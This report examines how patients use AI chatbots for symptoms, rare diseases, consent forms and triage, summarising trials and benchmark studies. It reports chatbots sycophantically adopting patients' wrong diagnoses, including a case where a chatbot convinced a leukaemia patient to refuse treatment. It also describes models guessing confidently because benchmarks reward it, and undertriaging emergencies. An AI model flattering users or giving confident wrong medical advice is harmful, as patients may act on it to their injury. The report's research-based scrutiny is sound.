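# Patients' use of AI chatbots for medical information: symptoms, rare diseases, consent forms and access to care

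## Background: medical chatbots, rare diseases and consent forms

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. Patients and carers now ask chatbots what a symptom means, whether it needs a doctor, what a laboratory result shows and what a consent form commits them to. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Microsoft said in March 2026 that it received over 50 million consumer health questions a day (Fortune, 2026). A Pew Research Center survey, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one medical reason.

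### How a language model produces an answer

Developers build an LLM in two stages. During pretraining, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model reproduces the statistical patterns of a very large collection of text. Post-training then makes the model more likely to give answers that human raters prefer or that score well on tests. When a patient types a question, the model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Some recent models first write out intermediate reasoning in the same way.

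Chatbots' sentences are nearly always grammatical, but that is not evidence that they are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models can write correct grammar and still get facts wrong. Spelling and grammar follow regular patterns, with countless examples in the training text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model whose training text contained the date once or never can still produce a plausible-looking date. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A false statement or non-existent reference that a model presents as fact is a fabrication, which many researchers call a "hallucination".

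Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at judging whether statements are valid. The proof assumes that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths and that the model's probabilities match the training text reasonably well. Under these conditions, a model must make some false statements if the text gives it no way to tell true from false. The result is simpler for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

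Post-training reduces these errors but leaves an incentive to guess. Most tests of LLMs give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Human raters add to this incentive because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). Patients can therefore infer little from a confident tone. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also cites a proof that no LLM can avoid fabrication on every possible input, but the proof doesn't establish how often fabrication occurs on the questions patients ask.

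Many chatbots can also search the web. The software adds text from the pages it retrieves to the model's input, so the answer can draw on those pages as well as on patterns from training. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used this search setting in ChatGPT and other assistants. Search helps most with recent or obscure facts, and it gives patients sources to check. It can also introduce errors, because a retrieved page may be poor or may not support the sentence that cites it. Kalai and colleagues extend their analysis to models with search. Chatbots don't always give references. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of surgical information, four of nine chatbots gave none until the researchers asked for them, and then all nine did. Chatbots can also fabricate references. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based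 medicine* found one fabricated citation from the model DeepSeek-R1.

An uploaded or connected medical record works in much the same way. Its text is added to the model's input, so the answer can refer to the patient's potassium level now and last year, rather than only to potassium in general. Errors and gaps in the record carry over into the answer. OpenAI warns that a record may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking. Microsoft's equivalent product searches a network of more than 50,000 US healthcare organisations, but *About Copilot Health* cautions that some providers are missing from it.

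### General chatbots, health products and symptom checkers

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek answer health questions. In January 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and fitness apps, and opened it to a small group outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. More than 70% of those users' health conversations still took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. On July 23 OpenAI began to release Health in ChatGPT, which can draw on connected records in any conversation if the user permits it. Adults in the United States can use it on free and paid plans.

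Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) described its aim as helping people make sense of information they already have. It is still in preview, available to US adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365, and it prioritises sources from established health organisations. Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare in the same week as ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT for Healthcare, the subject of OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* in November 2026, has a confusingly similar name but is for healthcare organisations, not patients.

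Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of US adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, though companies say their health chatbots are not meant for this. OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), a caveat that Futurism called self-defeating. Microsoft gives a similar warning about Copilot Health on a page that also suggests asking the product what symptoms might mean. In the European Union, a disclaimer may not keep a health chatbot from counting as a medical device, a category with its own safety rules, because regulators also look at design. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) lists seven design questions that affect this classification, including whether the chatbot serves a particular group of patients, how directly its replies guide treatment and whether it volunteers information.

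People also get AI answers without opening a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews put a generated summary on most search results pages. Futurism reported that a Guardian investigation found plenty of inaccurate health information in these summaries, some of it dangerous to follow. The summaries are based on short search phrases, which seldom include the person's age, medicines or medical history.

Symptom checkers are older than any of these products. A rule-based checker asks set questions and uses rules its developers wrote to move from each answer to another question or a conclusion. The same answers always produce the same result, and a developer can trace a mistake to a particular rule. However, the checker can handle only the complaints its rules cover. An LLM accepts any description, in any order, but may give different answers to the same question. In *An Underexplored Frontier*, Zhan,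 Hou and colleagues (2026) see the LLM's advantage over rule-based systems in conversation that adapts to the patient and can continue over months of illness.

### Rare diseases

The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. The US threshold is fewer than 200,000 people nationwide (about 1 in 1,700 at its present population), and Japan's is fewer than 50,000 (about 1 in 2,500). *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of distinct rare diseases at about 7,000.

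Zhan and colleagues use a total of 300 million rare-disease patients worldwide, an average of some 43,000 per disease. But about 350 of the diseases account for around 80% of diagnoses. If patients divide in the same proportion, those 350 diseases average nearly 700,000 patients each, and the others average about 9,000, or roughly one person in every 900,000.

Published estimates of how many people worldwide have a rare disease range from 300 million to 500 million. Researchers estimate the share of the population affected and multiply, rather than counting patients, so the totals vary with how they define rarity, which conditions they include (rare cancers and infections, for example) and how they allow for undiagnosed people. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, 300 million is just under 4% and 500 million about 6%. Blease and colleagues give 500 million alongside a share of 10%,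 but 10% would be more than 800 million, so at least one of their figures is wrong. The estimates support little more precision than "hundreds of millions".

Rare diseases are slow to diagnose partly because a family doctor may never have seen the disease, and because many begin with symptoms that common illnesses cause far more often. About 80% have a genetic origin, so confirming the diagnosis may require a genetic test that nobody thinks to order. Scientists describe some 250 new rare diseases each year, more than a clinician can realistically follow. In an Australian study that Blease and colleagues cite, about 30% of patients waited between 5 and 30 years for a definitive diagnosis. Blease and colleagues' own survey reached 115 patients and parents through US rare-disease organisations. Respondents had consulted an average of 7.3 professionals before the correct diagnosis. Diagnostic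 delay, the time from first symptoms to a correct diagnosis, varied widely among them, with 45 getting an answer within a year and 16 waiting more than ten years.

The main reason to expect LLMs to help with rare diseases is that their training text covers far more diseases than any one clinician sees. But work by Kalai and colleagues suggests caution about rare diseases, because a model is likely to get a detail wrong if it appears only once in the training text. Their bound on errors concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, however, and symptoms are not arbitrary in that way. Only tests on rare diseases can show how far the bound applies to medicine.

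### Consent forms

Before an operation, a course of treatment or a research study, a patient usually receives a consent form that sets out the purpose, risks and alternatives. The signature records the patient's agreement, but that agreement is valid only if the patient is able to make the decision and chooses freely, with a real option to refuse. The patient must also have and understand the information relevant to the decision, including what happens if they do nothing. For a young child, a parent normally decides.

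A form can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Twelve pages of legal and medical prose may contain every material risk and still leave most readers unsure what will happen to them, especially those who struggle to find, understand and use health information (low health literacy). A patient who understands every word may sign only because the surgeon is waiting. Research participants also need to know that they can leave, because a study exists to produce knowledge and may not benefit them. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, for example, respondents gave electronic consent before the first question, took part voluntarily and could withdraw until they submitted their answers.

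A chatbot that rewrites a consent form in plain words can help patients understand it. But the chatbot can also omit or understate a risk, and it does little to reduce pressure on patients to sign.

### Three kinds of evidence

Most published studies test a model alone. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) notes that they tend to use licensing-exam questions or vignettes, which are written cases with an agreed right answer. Other tests use questions like those patients ask. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 such questions to four chatbots and graded the 888 answers. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13%. OpenAI's test, HealthBench, scores answers against criteria that physicians wrote.

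Asking every model the same prepared questions allows a fair comparison and can reveal dangerous answers before a patient acts on one. It cannot show what patients would have typed or what they would have done with the reply. The results also become outdated quickly, since newer models have replaced those of 2025. Zhan and colleagues found only 12 studies of patient education and communication for rare diseases, nine of which relied on prepared questions.

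Researchers can instead give vignettes to members of the public, who question a chatbot as though the symptoms were their own, as a randomised trial from Oxford University did. If participants are randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not, researchers can attribute a difference in the two groups' decisions to the chatbot. They can also see where conversations fail, such as when a participant leaves out the decisive symptom or picks the wrong suggestion from a list that includes the right one. But the participants are not ill, so pain and fear don't affect how they describe the symptoms, and whoever wrote the vignette has already selected the relevant facts.

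Only evidence from real patients can show whether chatbots change their diagnoses, treatment or health. This evidence may come from surveys, conversation logs, medical records or trials. Surveys are the easiest to run, but their results are the hardest to interpret. In a survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 95% of people who used chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful, but people may well find a wrong answer helpful if it reassures them. In a survey by Blease and colleagues, 12 of 115 respondents said that AI had contributed to a formal diagnosis, and seven reported harm. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 12 would have been diagnosed anyway, and the seven don't include anyone who didn't notice that a chatbot had misled them. Three-quarters of the respondents had a university degree, so the results are a poor guide to how patients with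 less education fare.

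## Describing symptoms and weighing the suggested causes

A patient who asks a chatbot about a new symptom has to work out which facts matter and judge which possible cause fits them, tasks a doctor would otherwise do. Doctors call the questioning "taking a history" and the resulting list of possible causes a "differential diagnosis". The history is often enough to make the diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted.

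### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people describe symptoms and weigh suggested causes with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about common conditions, ranging from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each vignette, and the researchers merged their lists into an answer key. Each vignette also included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

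Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running GPT-4o, one Llama 3 and one Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. For most, this was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants imagined having the symptoms described in a vignette, named every condition they thought relevant and chose where to seek care. Each person worked through at most two vignettes, and each group produced 600 responses.

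When the researchers gave the full vignettes directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of chatbot users' answers had included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would have. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors had marked as red flags. The chatbot groups and the control group didn't differ significantly on where to seek care.

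Scores fell by about 26 percentage points between the full vignette and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. Participants could have avoided the larger drop without any medical knowledge by copying down every condition the chatbot mentioned, because the question asked for all relevant conditions and the researchers did not deduct marks for wrong ones.

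### What to tell the chatbot

To find out why conversations went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of them, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. One participant given the gallstones vignette didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that may point towards gallstones.

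People are brief about their own health too. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, used a language model to pick out 11,000 English-language health conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. The average message was about 18 words long, and 55% of the conversations ended after a single message. Some were general questions that need no medical history, such as what a vasectomy is. But patients with symptoms often don't know which details are important, and they have no chance to add them if the conversation ends after one message.

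Patients can use the questions doctors routinely ask as a checklist for describing a symptom: where it is, when it started and how suddenly, how it has changed, how bad it is, what it feels like, whether it comes and goes, and what makes it better or worse. A chatbot also needs the patient's age, long-term illnesses and medicines, and any pregnancy, recent surgery, recent travel or weakened immune system. Patients easily leave these details out because they seem unrelated to the symptom. For example, someone with a sore calf may not mention a long car journey, which raises the risk of a blood clot.

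"My stomach hurts, what is it?" could describe dozens of conditions. A more useful message might read: "I'm 52. For three weeks I've had pain under my right ribs, about 7 out of 10. It starts an hour after fatty meals and lasts two or three hours. I have no fever, and my skin isn't yellow. I take metformin for type 2 diabetes." The second message also mentions symptoms the patient doesn't have, which helps rule out causes.

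Leaving out one detail can change the advice a chatbot gives. In the Oxford trial, two participants using GPT-4o with the brain haemorrhage vignette both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That participant got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is the classic warning sign of this kind of haemorrhage, and without it the symptoms look more like a migraine.

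The word "suddenly" may not explain the whole difference, since chatbots can give different replies to identical messages. The omission also wasn't entirely the participant's fault. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be signs of meningitis, so the shorter message already called for urgent advice. A doctor who received it would have asked how the headache began.

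Extra detail can also mislead a model. In two of the 30 conversations, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more information. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. A patient who notices a reply dwelling on something mentioned only in passing can steer the conversation back to the main symptoms. One participant did this after Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, and then reached the right conclusion.

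### Letting the chatbot ask questions

Patients can't know every fact that matters, so much depends on whether the chatbot asks. Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a vague or misleading complaint and a description a clinician could work with. Most tests of medical LLMs start from a complete description, so they don't measure whether a model can close this gap.

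In July 2026 they tried four vignettes on models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each vignette opened with a short message that was vague or sounded harmless, and signs of danger appeared only in later messages. In one, the patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. The later messages mentioned diabetes, a skipped insulin injection and strange breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

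Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models answered the message about vomiting with home-care advice and a list of warning signs, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. All three recognised the danger once the patient mentioned skipping insulin. The exception was chest pain, where every model began with emergency warnings and asked questions. The problem was therefore greatest when the opening message sounded harmless.

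Eight of the 12 replies asked at least three useful questions, but several gave advice in the same message, and patients may not read as far as the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, a set of Google studies by Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), people discussed their own health concerns with experimental chatbots. When one chatbot placed its questions inside or after long answers, only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". All ten participants replied to the questions when a different version asked them for at least four turns before giving an answer, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately.

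The same team then built a chatbot that asked its questions in the main conversation and showed its answer so far in a separate column. They asked 130 people to try both this chatbot and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, on their own health questions. Gemini's first reply contained no question in 90.1% of the conversations that participants shared. Participants rated the questioning chatbot as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use in future. The researchers didn't measure whether its answers were more accurate.

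A much larger Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), did measure accuracy. It recruited US Fitbit app users who had symptoms of their own, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the standard questions of a medical history, and two chose their own questions. An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant had received from a clinician.

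The four versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that didn't. Versions that followed the standard medical questions were correct in 77.5% of cases, and versions that chose their own questions were correct in 72.1%, but this difference could be due to chance. The benefit therefore seems to come from interviewing the user at all, rather than from a particular list of questions.

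These figures are limited because only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers couldn't confirm those diagnoses from medical records. Some people already knew their diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which may have shaped what they wrote. In a separate comparison, three family doctors read 517 of the conversations and drew up their own lists of possible diagnoses, which were less accurate than SymptomAI's. But the doctors couldn't ask their own questions, so the result doesn't show that SymptomAI would outperform a consultation.

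A patient can ask an ordinary chatbot to interview them, for example by writing, "Before you suggest any causes, ask me the questions most likely to change how urgent this is." Hua and colleagues tested a longer instruction of this kind by giving it to the models before the conversation began. The number of first replies that gave advice before the patient had answered any questions fell from nine of 12 to none.

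The instruction didn't ensure that the models asked the right question. In a further test, another LLM played the patient and revealed medical facts only when asked. The patient revealed the long car journey in all six conversations about calf pain. Diabetes was mentioned in one of three ordinary conversations about vomiting, and in none of the three with the instruction, until the script had the patient mention skipping insulin. The test used four vignettes with one run of each, so it shows that such failures can occur but not how often. Still, it gives patients good reason to mention long-term illnesses and medicines without being asked.

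### Choosing among the suggested causes

Even when the Oxford participants received a correct suggestion, they often didn't use it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

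Weighing the suggested causes is difficult for anyone without medical training. Every condition on the list is there because it matches some of the patient's symptoms, and the patient may not recognise the importance of a detail that separates one condition from another, such as how quickly a headache reached its worst. Two of the participants whose conversations the researchers read seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner instead. One of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", although a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy.

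Patients also can't tell from a good experience whether they made the right choice. Participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they identified fewer relevant conditions.

To compare the causes as a doctor would, patients can ask the chatbot which symptoms fit each one, which don't, and what question or test would tell them apart. They can also ask how common each condition is among people like them (its base rate). A common illness with slightly unusual symptoms is often more likely than a rare one that matches perfectly. But an unlikely cause that needs treatment today deserves attention before a likely one that will pass by itself. None of these studies tested whether asking for this information leads patients to better conclusions.

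Patients also don't have to settle on a single cause. The Oxford participants discarded correct answers when they narrowed the list of suggested causes themselves, and a patient who is already going to see a clinician can bring the whole list.

### Leading questions and agreement

The wording of a patient's question can limit the causes a chatbot suggests. Several Oxford participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" Stress can contribute to so many symptoms that the answer is nearly always some form of yes, and the reply may not mention other causes. An open question, such as "What could cause this?", leaves room for other explanations.

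Mentioning stress also makes the chatbot more likely to write about stress, because each word of its reply depends on the conversation so far. Post-training adds a tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that preference models reward agreement. These models learn which answers human raters favour, and developers use their scores to train chatbots.

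Manoranjan and colleagues measured this tendency in nine models, using 1,391 cases from medical exam questions and published case reports. Another LLM played the patient and described the symptoms, and the model under test listed its five most likely diagnoses. Over the next three turns, the simulated patient insisted on a diagnosis of its own but gave no new medical information. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations. This rose to 43.0% when the simulated patient claimed to have a rare condition and a long history of being dismissed by doctors.

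The results varied widely between models and between beliefs. Gemma-3-27B, an open model that anyone can download, accepted a disease that the researchers had invented in half of its conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, did so in 2.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5, the model behind the free version of Claude, never did. Both accepted a wrong diagnosis more often when it was close to the right one, GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7%. A patient who has read about their symptoms is far more likely to arrive with a plausible mistake than with an imaginary disease.

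In many cases, the model changed its leading diagnosis when a simulated patient mildly disagreed without suggesting another. This happened more often than with most of the simulated patients who did suggest one. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to test an answer, because doubt alone may make the model drop a correct diagnosis. Not every change was for the worse, since many of the case reports were difficult and the model's original diagnosis may also have been wrong.

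A chatbot's agreement can do serious harm when a patient acts on it. Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. His son contacted two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and both contradicted the chatbot's account. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him.

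Patients can check whether their own suspicion has shaped the answer by opening a new conversation and describing only the symptoms. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations, so this works best with the memory feature off. If the chatbot no longer suggests the suspected cause, it probably did so before because the patient had mentioned it. If it still suggests that cause, this is weak evidence for it, since the patient may still have described the symptoms in a way that fits.

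### Why exam scores and simulated patients mislead

Developers often cite exam results to support claims about their models' medical ability. Bean and colleagues therefore gave their three models 236 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten vignettes. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. For every model and vignette, this score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition using the same model. In several cases, models scored above 80% on a topic where participants scored below 20%.

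An exam question puts the important facts into one paragraph and offers a few possible answers. The model doesn't have to find out what the patient left out, and nobody has to understand its reply. A high score shows that a model can use medical facts when it has them, but that was not the main difficulty in the trial.

Simulated patients did not accurately predict how people performed in Bean and colleagues' experiment, though they seem closer to real use because the model has to hold a conversation. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the role of the participant, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, and they were no more likely to do well on the vignettes on which humans did well.

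The simulated participants were also too alike. Each model went through each vignette ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, they chose the right place to seek care either all ten times or never. Real people describe the same illness in different ways, forget things and misread advice, whereas an LLM playing a patient has the whole vignette in its input and tends to describe it similarly each time.

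The same caution applies to the newer evidence on missed questions and on agreement, which also comes from scripted or simulated patients.

### Newer models and people with real symptoms

The Oxford trial tested models from 2024, so its results may not apply to today's far more capable ones. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether patients would benefit. Participants struggled mainly with what to tell the chatbot and how to use its suggestions, and medical knowledge alone doesn't solve either problem. A better model could help with both by asking for missing facts and explaining how the causes differ. However, the models Hua and colleagues tested in July 2026 still tended to give advice before asking for missing facts, and those Manoranjan and colleagues tested still sometimes deferred to a patient's mistake.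 Neither study measured what human users concluded.

The participants also weren't ill, which may have made them read long replies less carefully than a worried patient would. But they had a written account of the symptoms in front of them, which made the task easier. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Breda and colleagues provide the best evidence that acting isn't the only reason for incomplete descriptions, because their participants had real symptoms and the chatbots still did better when they interviewed the participants. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of causes, not the participants' own conclusions, so their study doesn't show whether real patients choose better from such a list.

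The comparison with ordinary sources is also dated, because the AI summaries that now appear on most search results pages were still uncommon during the Oxford trial, and the control group often ended up on the NHS website. The vignettes covered only common conditions, whose symptoms many people already recognise, so the results might differ for rare ones.

A Chinese trial could show whether a later model does better. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (NCT07250516) is a randomised comparison of DeepSeek with a search engine among 6,360 adults in mainland China. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, listed up to three possible causes in order of likelihood and chose how soon to seek care. They then used DeepSeek-V3 or R1, or a search engine, and answered again. The researchers also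 gave the vignettes to 33 experienced doctors and to four models working alone. The trial ran from April to July 2025, but its registry entry contains no results.

Asking for an answer both before and after participants used the tool improves on the Oxford design, because it shows whether the tool led participants to correct a mistake or abandon a correct guess. However, the researchers excluded people who answered "don't know", some of whom the tool may have failed to help. They also excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, but set the limit at three minutes for the search group. If this removed more careless participants from one group than from the other, it could bias the comparison.

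Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan are testing a chatbot designed around the Oxford findings. Their trial, *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* (NCT07728513), began in July 2026, and they aim to recruit 220 adults. To address incomplete descriptions, they instruct GPT-4o to ask about the patient's history before it suggests anything. To help patients choose between causes, they also make it list the possible conditions, the approximate likelihood of each and a recommended level of care. The control group uses standard GPT-4o, and both groups can also search the web. Because the new version changes both the questions and the layout of the answer, the trial can show whether the combination helps but not which change is responsible. The researchers expect to finish in July 2027, about three years after GPT-4o's release.

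## Deciding whether to seek care, and how urgently

A patient with a list of possible causes still has to decide what level of care they need and how soon, which is called triage. Undertriage is advice to seek less urgent care than the illness needs, such as telling someone who is having a stroke to book an appointment. Overtriage is advice to seek more urgent care than necessary, such as sending someone with a cold to an emergency department.

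An unnecessary visit takes time and money, while a missed emergency can kill. If delay in an emergency does 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, seeking emergency care is the better choice whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1%. (The threshold is the harm from an unnecessary visit divided by the sum of the two harms.) Good triage therefore sends many people to hospital who turn out not to have an emergency.

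Frequent overtriage is also dangerous, because it crowds emergency departments and may lead people to ignore warnings. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-BENCH*, compare such warnings to medication alerts in hospital software, which staff often override. People aren't especially good at triage without help, either. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review in which laypeople's accuracy ranged from 47% to 62% across four studies.

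### Right diagnosis, wrong urgency

A person having an asthma attack may need two puffs of an inhaler or an ambulance, depending on how severe the attack is, how fast it is getting worse and whether treatment at home is working. A diagnosis of asthma doesn't establish any of these. Doctors can also recognise a possible emergency before they have a diagnosis, as when they send a patient with crushing chest pain to hospital without knowing the cause.

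In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) assessed diagnosis and urgency separately. They simulated conversations between doctors and patients about headache and facial pain, covering 33 diagnoses, and varied how much of the medical history each transcript contained. With a complete history, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses 97.5% of the time, but recommended routine follow-up or self-management in 7.0% of the cases that threatened life or sight. When the transcript contained only a fifth of the history, it did so in 42.9% of those cases.

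Some of that increase came from missed diagnoses, which also became more common as information was removed. But the models sometimes listed a brain haemorrhage as a possible cause and still advised against a lumbar puncture, a test that can detect the bleeding. A doctor with so little information would ask for more or assume the worst until tests ruled it out. The models could not ask for more, and the triage question made them choose one of four levels of care, with no option to answer that the information was insufficient.

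### The ChatGPT Health study

The most widely cited triage figures come from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues' *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They tested OpenAI's health product through its ordinary web page from 9 to 11 January 2026, soon after its launch. They logged the underlying model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.

The main analysis used 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three doctors classified each case independently and then agreed on the right level of care. Half the scenarios had a single right answer, and the rest were "edge cases" in which either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable.

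The researchers entered each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether family or friends had played the symptoms down. This produced 960 answers. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first. The results for scenarios with a single right answer were:

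| Level of care the doctors chose | Undertriaged | Correct | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | not possible | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 51.6% | 48.4% | not possible |

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers, all about two emergencies that were still developing. ChatGPT Health undertriaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis in five of 32. The researchers also tested four emergencies with unmistakable symptoms: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those answers.

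In one version of the asthma case, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The researchers considered the patient's raised carbon dioxide level, together with the other results, a sign of impending respiratory failure. In 13 of 16 answers, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Several explanations listed the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, but this shows only that the attack has not yet reached its most dangerous stage. ChatGPT Health could also misjudge the urgency of ketoacidosis even when it identified the condition. In one answer, it described the results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but did not send the patient to the emergency department.

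The 64.8% overtriage rate is also based on only four conditions: a sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise and rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health overtriaged these cases in 34.4% of its answers when it had measurements and in 95.3% when it had only symptoms and history. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a patient at home can't tell whether rectal bleeding comes from haemorrhoids. Overtriage here also includes advice to see a doctor in the next few weeks, which is much less of a burden than a trip to hospital.

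### When family or friends play symptoms down

In edge cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when the message included reassurance from family or friends and in 3.3% when it didn't (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The odds ratio is larger than one calculated from the two percentages alone because the statistical model allows for some scenarios shifting much more readily than others.

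Hua and colleagues note in their study of vague opening messages that most shifts were towards less urgent care. But only three of the 480 edge-case answers advised less urgent care than the doctors accepted. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, reassurance made no significant difference. Patients can still avoid the problem by leaving out other people's opinions and describing only what they observed.

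ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent in showing a notice with crisis resources when someone described suicidal thoughts. The notice appeared in only 41 of 224 answers across seven such scenarios. In one scenario, where the person had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no vital signs or laboratory values, and in none of the 16 when these were included. Someone with suicidal thoughts should contact a crisis line or emergency service whether or not a notice appears.

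### The dispute over the answer format

The American Academy of Family Physicians repeated the finding in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, reporting that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of "true emergencies". In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji advised patients not to use public LLMs for diagnosis or triage.

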